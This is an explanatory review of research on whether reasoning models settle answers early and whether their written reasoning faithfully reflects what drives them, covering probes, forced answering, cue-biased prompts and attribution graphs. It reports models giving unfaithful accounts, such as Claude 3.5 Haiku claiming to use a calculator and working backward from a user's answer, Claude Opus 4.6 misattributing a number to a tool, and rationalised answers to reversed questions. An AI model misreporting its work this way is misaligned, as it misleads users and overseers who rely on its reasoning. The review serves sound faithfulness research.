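Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model already answered correctly without reasoning. They also required reasoning to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Their sample therefore provides little evidence about correct first guesses. It also provides little evidence about wrong first guesses that the model keeps to the end, because reasoning that ends in a confident wrong answer can hardly meet the second condition.

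Those missing cases matter for any claim about bias. *Concise-9B* (2026), a study of how to shorten a reasoning model's thinking, checked the answer every 2,048 tokens and found that 65–67% of the thinking came after the answer stopped changing when the final answer was right, and 59% when it was wrong. An answer that settles early can therefore be wrong, and a model can keep checking it without correcting it.

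The exclusions also help explain why Boppana and colleagues stress the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. The second study removed the problems its models could answer at once, the kind that produced the strongest effect in the first, leaving less variation in difficulty to affect the results. Performativity rates also differed by model. On GPQA-Diamond, the rate for GPT-OSS 120B was about 19 times DeepSeek-R1's. Both factors probably matter. The studies also measure different things: how far the text lags behind the activations, and how far through the reasoning the answer settles.

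### Changing the numbers on either side

Scalena and colleagues tested whether text after the boundary matters by changing numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to AIME problems. They moved each selected number up or down by one to five, then made the model answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
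| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The contrast is large, but the two conditions kept different text. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so the model had only the damaged part. When they changed numbers after the boundary, the model could still read the undamaged first part. A fairer comparison would keep the whole text in both conditions. Changing half the later numbers also changed 28% of answers, so errors after the boundary can affect the answer.

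Tests like this may also detect where the answer is written rather than where the model works it out. If the boundary sentence is "So the product is 408", changing 408 to 411 may lead the model to copy 411. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that corrupting the last third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a statement of the answer, but by only 4 points without that statement. When correct working ended in a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly gave that answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model almost never did.

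### Do models decide early and explain later?

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, kept the questions that models can answer at once. They forced the model to answer after every sentence and recorded the last point at which the answer changed. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed on only 32% of questions. When it did, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

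The 32% combines tasks that behave very differently. These are Qwen3-4B's results for each one:

| Task | Answer never changed | Reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a tool | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 42.6% |

"Decide early" is a good description of selecting a tool. On mathematics, the answer changed during the reasoning on four problems out of five.

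The amount of reasoning after the last change also needs a baseline, because some reasoning would follow the last change even if answers changed at random points. With two random changes, an average of one third of the reasoning comes after the second. Datta and colleagues also analysed a smoothed version of their data, which ignores brief flips such as C to B and back to C. On the mathematics problems where Qwen3-4B's smoothed answer changed, it changed about twice on average, and 52% of the reasoning followed the last change. Answers therefore settle earlier than random timing would predict, but by less than the 52% alone suggests.

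The pattern also appears on hard questions. On AIME 2026, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions), 32–67% of the reasoning came after the answer last changed.

### Answers that settle only at the end

On some tasks, a probe cannot read the answer until the model has almost finished. In Xu and colleagues' odd-or-even counting task, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit of the sequence, where guessing gives 0.50. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. The whole sequence had been in the question from the start, so only the count was missing. In a second task, the model had to decide whether a path joined two points in a network, and the probe could read the answer only when the written reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

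Xu and colleagues describe this as a short planning horizon. They also tested whether a probe could predict upcoming tokens from the model's activations. The correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined after that. The length of the reasoning looked predictable in the counting task only because longer sequences take longer to count, and the sequence's length is visible in the question.

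Mendi and Bent found a similarly late change in the decision to speak up in a group conversation. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, their probe did no better than the text-only classifier, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.68. Its performance jumped only at the end. They point out that a probe at the end may simply pick up what the model has just written, so its success isn't evidence that the model represented the same reason earlier.

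These results are consistent with the early answers on MMLU if the timing depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 can recall the meaning of a term in a single pass, but Qwen3-32B has to count a long sequence in steps.

### The answer available now and the answer to come

Forced answering finds the answer a model would give if it stopped reasoning now, which can differ from the answer it will reach if it continues. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) showed this in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, using 90 points at which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already had the right answer to a competition problem. At each point, they inserted a remark, written as if by the model, that it had made an error and that the answer should be a particular wrong number.

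When forced to answer straight after the remark, the model was right in only 32.2% of cases and matched the wrong number in 64.4%. When allowed to continue, it ended with the right answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the remark. A researcher relying on forced answering would have concluded that the model had changed its answer, although it almost always went back to the right one.

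This result also complicates the idea that late reasoning has no effect, because the extra reasoning restored the right answer after the misleading remark. In an ordinary run, the answer is already right, so checking it changes nothing and looks redundant.

Restarting the model several times from the same point tests more directly whether an answer is settled. Zhou and colleagues did this at 379 points where the same model had the right answer, generating four new continuations from each. At 348 of those points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Overall, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss.

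Even if new continuations from a point in the reasoning consistently end in the same answer, that doesn't prove that the model has decided by then. If a capable model restarts from the very beginning of 17 × 24, nearly every run will end in 408, because correct working produces 408. The outcome is predictable before the model has computed anything. For an answer to count as decided at some point, it should already be available there, new continuations from there should end in it, and there should be evidence that they keep the answer instead of working it out again.

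DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about Python shows why the second condition matters. At first, the probe predicted the option that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model discussed the choices. The model then identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. The probe had read the first answer with high confidence even though the model had not settled on it.

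Forced answering also has practical problems. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which tests ways to shorten reasoning, reports that some models keep reasoning in the answer section if their thinking is cut off very early. The result reflects more reasoning than the researchers intended. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) excludes replies that resume the calculation for this reason. It also reports separately whether the right answer is available at a given point and whether it remains available at every later point.

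### A decision or the next word?

The main objection to probes comes from Han and colleagues, who argue that a probe may detect the candidate a model is about to write rather than the one it has chosen. Suppose a model is solving a puzzle with three suspects, Ann, Bob and Cal, and will conclude that Cal did it. Just before it writes "Bob" in "Bob was at home", its activations must contain what it needs to produce that word. The same is true of "Cal" in "So it was Cal", so a probe for the final answer could succeed there just by detecting the next word.

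Their data from Qwen3.5-4B's logic puzzles fit this worry. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, a probe identified it 18% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe's accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. If the probe were detecting a lasting decision, its accuracy should not drop as soon as the model has written the answer.

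To separate the two signals, the researchers looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the same activations, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1% of the time.

The two targets have different baselines. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The candidate about to appear is always a wrong one, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would already succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. The researchers subtract these baselines, averaged over the puzzles, to get what they call the emission gap:

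emission gap = (.966 − .234) − (.221 − .186) ≈ .70

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with a gap of .575. As in their MMLU test, Han and colleagues checked the final-answer probe with an artificial signal. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe scored .317 on Qwen's activations, though again a natural signal might look different.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the activations from just before the model mentioned one candidate with those from just before it mentioned another. The next candidate changed accordingly in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. In these puzzles, the candidate the model is about to mention is largely separate from its final answer.

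The final-answer probe failed here, as it should when the model hasn't worked out the answer yet. A successful readout is harder to interpret when the next candidate is also the final answer, which mostly happens near the conclusion, because the probe may be detecting only the next candidate. That is a less likely explanation for the earlier finding of a successful readout at the end of an MMLU question, when the model is not yet about to name an option.

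### When the final answer is the stronger signal

Han and colleagues also found a clear counterexample. They let Qwen3-8B reason about MMLU questions and used the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues. One probe predicted the next option the model would mention, and another predicted its final answer. At positions where those two options differed, the first probe beat always picking the most common letter by 23 percentage points, and the second beat it by 63.

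The final-answer probe was already 40 points above its baseline before the model had mentioned any option, so it was not just detecting a letter in the text. It also predicted the model's choice rather than the correct answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

The size of the difference between the two targets is hard to interpret. The next option is a harder target because it keeps changing during the reasoning, while the final answer stays the same. This experiment also differs from the puzzle experiment in its model, questions, positions and type of probe, so nobody knows which of these differences reversed the result. The researchers tried to run both models on both tasks, but the new probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles. They don't treat this as evidence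 that the information was absent, since a probe that has not learned anything can't show what the activations contain.

The counterexample supports the claim that a reasoning model can contain its eventual answer to a general knowledge question before writing it, but it doesn't show when the model committed to that answer. A strong readout may reflect only a leaning that later reasoning could still overturn, as in the Python example.

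### Readable directions that do not steer

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether, when a probe finds a direction that separates two kinds of reasoning, pushing the activations along it turns one kind into the other. It uses ChainSearch, a version of the numbers game from the television programme *Countdown*, in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the move 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end, while 10 × 50 = 500 allows 500 − 75 = 425. The researchers trained a model with only 3 million parameters to write out its search, including where it backtracks. Because the game is simple, they could calculate at every step whether the target was still within reach.

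Simple probes predicted whether the model would finish with a correct solution, doing better than chance early in the search and reaching an AUC of about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then steered the model along three kinds of direction: the one the probe learned, the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect solutions, and one optimised to make correct answers more likely.

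None of the interventions reliably helped. In the main tests on attention heads, the best result was 5 wrong answers corrected out of 256 problems. Both the difference of averages and the optimised direction achieved this, but the first also turned 4 right answers wrong and the second turned 3 wrong. The probe's direction, applied to all 22 heads, corrected 3 answers and turned 7 right answers wrong. Steering did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backed up.

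A likely reason is that "this search is going well" describes the model's situation but doesn't specify the next move. A direction for a particular answer does specify an outcome, and Cox and colleagues could flip answers by steering along one. ChainSearch therefore doesn't contradict their results, and a model this small may not represent correctness as a large one does. But ChainSearch does show that an AUC of 0.94 doesn't guarantee that the model uses the direction the probe found.

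Failed steering also proves little by itself. Han and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B along the direction their probe used. As a check, they first steered at the point where the model states its answer, because an effect should be easy to get there. None of the 400 answers changed, so they concluded that their method had not worked and made no claim about the model.

### Controls for a convincing study

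No study has yet combined the checks that would show when a model decides. Most of them already exist separately:

- Keep the questions that the model can answer without reasoning, and those it gets wrong, and report each group separately. Otherwise the sample leaves out the first guesses most relevant to bias.
- Measure how well the text of the question predicts the answer without any activations, as Mendi and Bent did.
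- Train a second probe, at the same positions, to predict the next candidate the model will mention. Then check that both probes have learned something and can detect a weak artificial signal.
- At each point, compare the forced answer with several new continuations. Include points where the text has been made misleading, since that is where the two came apart.
- Follow the same solutions from start to finish. Easy problems tend to end early, so an average over the solutions still running can fall even when no answer gets worse. Zhou and colleagues found that this explained the apparent decline in accuracy with longer reasoning in every case where they saw one.
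- When corrupting the text, keep the same amount of it in every condition and remove explicit statements of the answer. Garcia adds that researchers should first confirm that the model needs the reasoning at all, and then corrupt every part of it in turn.
- Change the early answer inside the model, stop interfering, and let the model reason on its own. The method should first pass a test in which an effect is certain, and an equally strong push in an unrelated direction should have no such effect. If the final answer still follows the changed one, the early answer was doing something, which no readout can show.

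## Whether first guesses influence answers without being stated

A model could write out its working for 17 × 24 and still end with the number it was likely to give from the start. Suppose that after reading the question, it is already likely to answer 398. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58 (the correct product is 68), and adds them to get 398. The model may have written 58 because it leads to 398, though a reader would probably take it for an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

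To establish this, a researcher would have to show four things about the same solution:

1. The model favoured 398 before it began to write.
2. The preference lasted into the reasoning.
3. It changed the reasoning or the final answer.
4. The model left it out of the text.

Early preferences are easiest to find on easy questions. Cox and colleagues used probes to predict models' answers before the models wrote any reasoning. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on questions about anachronisms but did much worse on logic puzzles.

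Evidence that a preference lasts is weaker. When Dang and colleagues made a model answer partway through counting letters, its initial preference for 2 had usually disappeared once it had spelled out the word. But even a brief preference can affect the final answer. If it makes the model write 58, every later forward pass can use the 58, and correct addition then leads to 398 even if the preference has gone.

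A first guess might also only prolong the reasoning, the effect Dang and colleagues mainly studied. That wastes computation but doesn't make the answer wrong. Their strawberry example also fails the last condition, because DeepSeek-R1 stated its guess, writing that it remembered two Rs. Implanting false beliefs did make the model's answers less accurate, and steering led models to invent facts to support a changed answer. But in both cases, the researchers introduced the bias.

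### Answers planted in the prompt

The simplest way to bias a model is to put an answer in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, adding misleading cues to questions, and found that models could give biased answers without mentioning the cue in their explanations. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it to see whether the answer changed. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged an open suggestion more often than a less obvious cue in the question's metadata.

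Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, examined how such a cue reaches the answer. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a randomly chosen option. The cue was either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that option or a block of metadata that listed it as the answer. When a model switched to the cued option, GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the cue, which required more than just mentioning the professor.

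Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in its final answer after each step of the reasoning. If a cue settles the answer immediately, confidence might start at 0.9 and stay there. If the cue influences the answer through the reasoning, confidence might start at 0.3 and climb to 0.9. They expected confidence to stay flat when a model didn't acknowledge the cue. But in two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the reasoning often guided the model towards the cued answer without the model acknowledging the cue. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, confidence was high from the start and fairly stable, even when the model did acknowledge the cue.

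A model's reasoning can therefore influence its answer while leaving out other causes of that answer. Tests like those of Lanham and colleagues measure only the reasoning's influence, so they can't detect the causes it leaves out.

### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced what a planted answer does inside a model. They computed attribution graphs for three of Claude 3.5 Haiku's worked solutions.

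One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Haiku reached its answer by computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, Haiku sometimes reconsidered its answer but always reached the correct result in the end.

Another problem required cos(23423), which Haiku can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku seems to have guessed. The method misses some computation, so Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out that general knowledge about cosines influenced the guess. The cosine of a random angle is most likely to be near 1 or −1. About 29% of values are above 0.9 or below −0.9, and about 6% are between −0.1 and 0.1.

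Haiku's claim about the calculator is unfaithful, but it isn't evidence of a first guess, because Haiku may have produced the number only when it reached that step.

In the third solution, Haiku again had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed Haiku working backwards:

1. The user's suggestion activated features for "4".
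2. The 5 in the problem, together with the phrase "Multiplying this by 5" in Haiku's response, activated features for "5". The graph also contained features for "divide by 5".
3. These combined in features for "4 / 5 → 0.8".
4. Those features promoted the output "8", and Haiku gave 0.8 as the cosine.
5. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gave 4, which appeared to confirm the user's answer.

The model worked backward from the 4 to get its value for the cosine, although its written solution derives the 4 from the cosine. The actual cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755.

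To test this account, the researchers suppressed the feature groups one at a time. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. Suppressing "4 / 5 → 0.8" or the features that promote "8" made an 8 less likely. They also changed the suggested answer, and Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. If the user suggested 3, for example, working backwards would require a cosine of 0.6.

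This is strong evidence that an answer available in advance can change a step of the reasoning while the model presents that step as a calculation. But the user supplied the early answer, and it stayed in the prompt, where every later token could attend to it, so Haiku didn't have to keep a guess of its own in its activations. The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because the method takes attention as given. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they might find.

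### Opposite questions with the same answer

Researchers can look for a model's own bias without any cue by asking a question in both directions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The correct answer to exactly one question in each pair was yes. They asked each question ten times, with instructions to think step by step, and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

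- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On questions of that kind, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that leaning.

For example, suppose a model answers yes to 58% of questions about which of two films came out later, when yes is correct for only 50%. For one pair of films, it is right nine times out of ten when the correct answer is yes, but only two times out of ten when the correct answer is no. The pair counts because this 70-point gap is in the same direction as the model's overall bias towards yes.

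The table gives the results for five models. In a second test, the researchers also let the models answer "N/A" if neither yes nor no was clearly right.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Unfaithful pairs with "N/A" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.1% |

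Some reasoning models had even lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the questions remained ambiguous after filtering. Ambiguity could therefore explain much of the lowest rates, but not GPT-4o-mini's.

In one case, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered yes all 25 times. When they reversed the order of the films, it answered yes 23 times out of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but gave *Puratchikkaaran* an earlier date when answering the first question and a later one when answering the second. When they asked directly for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, without extended thinking, the model said it didn't know.

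Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its facts the same but changed its argument. When the researchers asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

These answers look like rationalisations of a conclusion the model had already reached, but the order of the names might instead affect which date the model recalls, and the date might then determine the answer. In that case, the written reasoning would correctly describe the main cause. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often each kind of inconsistency occurred in the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs. In the median model, only the argument changed in 18% of those pairs, which recall can't explain.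 Only the facts changed in 52%, so recall remains a possible explanation for those.

To find out whether the bias was present before the reasoning, the researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations over the prompt to predict how often the model would answer yes to each kind of question. The best probe explained 67% of the variation on topics left out of its training. That figure is probably too high, because the probe was picked as the best from many combinations of layer and position. The researchers did not steer the model along the direction they found, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

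The bias they found applies to a category of questions, such as whether one film came out later than another. It is a statistical prior over "yes" and "no" rather than a first guess about two particular films. A guess that *Taal* is the later film should produce opposite answers when the question is reversed. The study is good evidence that models have undisclosed biases of their own that affect answers to ordinary questions, but much weaker evidence about guesses at the answer to a particular problem.

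### Strong beliefs and the reasoning that follows

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* comes closer to first guesses because it measures what a model believes about each question. It estimates that belief from the probabilities the model gives the options when it answers directly, and separates two stages at which the belief could matter:

P(reasoning and answer | question, belief) = P(reasoning | question, belief) × P(answer | question, reasoning, belief)

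An unstated first guess of 398 for 17 × 24 could make the model more likely to write that 17 × 4 is 58 instead of 68. It could also make the model answer 398 after correct working that ends in 408. A reader could detect the second effect from the text alone, because the answer would contradict the working.

To separate the stages, the researchers had four other language models read the reasoning and vote on which option it supported. They also measured how wrong the original belief was:

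difficulty = log P(most favoured wrong option) − log P(correct option)

If a model gives a wrong option 60% probability and the correct one 20%, the difficulty is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative value means the model already favours the correct option.

On common-sense questions, Mistral-7B's final answers became steadily less accurate as difficulty rose, but its ability to follow its own reasoning changed much less. So on the questions where it was most confidently wrong, most of the errors were already in the reasoning. When its belief was strong, it also wrote more to defend one option and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others.

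This pattern would be expected if beliefs bias the reasoning, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers compared different questions without changing the model's belief about any of them, so a misleading question could have caused both the wrong belief and the wrong reasoning. The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning.

How often a model keeps its first answer depends heavily on its training. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared answers before and after reasoning, the answer changed in 65% of cases for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but in only 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The models that changed their answers most often also started out less certain. Most of the questions came from sets on which written reasoning usually helps little.

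QwQ-32B's confidence often shifted noticeably during its reasoning even when its answer stayed the same, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning only justified a first guess. When the models trained by reinforcement learning changed an answer, they corrected a mistake more often than the instruction-tuned models did.

### Stored answers in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two cases where an answer the model already held conflicted with a tool's result or its own working.

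In one test, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. An attribution graph showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the description of the program, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, it drew on both the tool's 492 and its own earlier result, and the earlier result had more influence.

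This case comes close to meeting all four conditions. The model computed the early answer itself, the answer lasted until the model wrote its report, the answer changed the number the model wrote, and the model wrongly attributed that number to the tool. But the model was reporting a result rather than reasoning its way to one, and its early answer was correct. Anthropic's analysis suggests that the model didn't insert the number to deceive, although features related to deception became active after it wrote the false report.

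In the other case, Opus 4.6 was working out the area of a triangle during training and reached the equation −½S = −12. It repeatedly calculated that S was 24 but kept writing that the answer was 48. It wrote that it was doing this by accident, suggested that a demon had possessed it, and finally submitted the wrong answer, 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing".

The cause was probably an error in the training data. The answer key for this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its description of a token in the problem gave 48 as the standard answer.

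Here a remembered answer overrode correct working, a much more serious effect than extra checking. The conflict was visible in the text, where the model switched between the two numbers, but the model attributed it to a demon instead of its training. Because training had reinforced the memorised answer, 48, it may have had far more influence than an ordinary first guess would. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong answer keys. It did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use, and expects it to be rare outside training.

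### Does an undisclosed guess do any harm?

Cox and colleagues point out that a correct early answer may be harmless or even useful. They imagine a model that can answer an easy question immediately but has to continue from reasoning that contains a mistake. If the model ignores the mistake and answers correctly, its reasoning is unfaithful, but that is arguably better than following the mistake to a wrong answer.

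A user who only wanted the solution to the mathematics problem would be satisfied with 491, but one checking whether the tool worked would be misled. A similar problem arises with proofs. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes reached correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult university mathematics contest, through clearly illogical steps. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right final answer but did not prove it. The model tested a single example for n = 2, then claimed that careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

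Hard problems often leave little room for first guesses because models need the written steps to solve them. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, written reasoning raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on algebra problems from 24% to 53%, so the model could not have known most of those extra answers in advance. But a model that needs the steps can still be biased. Haiku ignored the user's suggestion when it could work out the square root itself, but followed it when it could not work out the cosine. Two problems are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a model may be most open to bias at the steps it can't do.

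Written reasoning can also inform a reader without reporting every cause of an answer. For example, a correct worked sum is useful even though it leaves out the parallel pathways behind each small addition. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that gives a false cause from reasoning that omits an important part of the decision, and notes that researchers don't traditionally call the second kind unfaithful. A model that never mentions its first guess may therefore have written nothing false.

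The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that people overstate what unfaithful reasoning means for AI safety, and that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems while conveying less than written reasoning does. One result in *Would this change your answer?* supports this argument. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, interpretability tools added nothing useful beyond the transcript. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) takes a less favourable view of written reasoning, but still concludes that it often helps models reach answers, though it is often an imperfect report of how they did so.

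### Relying on written reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for casting doubt on an answer than for confirming it. A false premise or a missing step is a good reason for doubt, but a model that argues convincingly for one answer may argue just as convincingly for the opposite answer when someone reverses the question.

Users can apply some of the researchers' tests themselves. Someone who has told a model "I got 4" can ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the 4. For a comparison, they can swap the two items and check that the answer changes. If the model claims to have used a calculator or reports what a tool returned, the tool's record is better evidence than the model's account.

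Training may also make models disclose more of what influences their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method called verbalization fine-tuning, which reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6% in one study. They suggest penalising models that give the same answer to logically opposite questions.

How much an undisclosed guess matters also depends on whether the reader can check the steps. If a preference for 398 leads a model to write that 17 × 4 is 58, anyone can find the mistake without knowing about the preference. Checking the *Taal* answer requires looking up two release dates. If a manager asks which of two applicants to hire, a bias could affect only which true facts the model mentions, so checking each statement would find nothing wrong. Reversing the order of the applicants, or asking for the best case for the applicant it didn't choose, might expose the bias.
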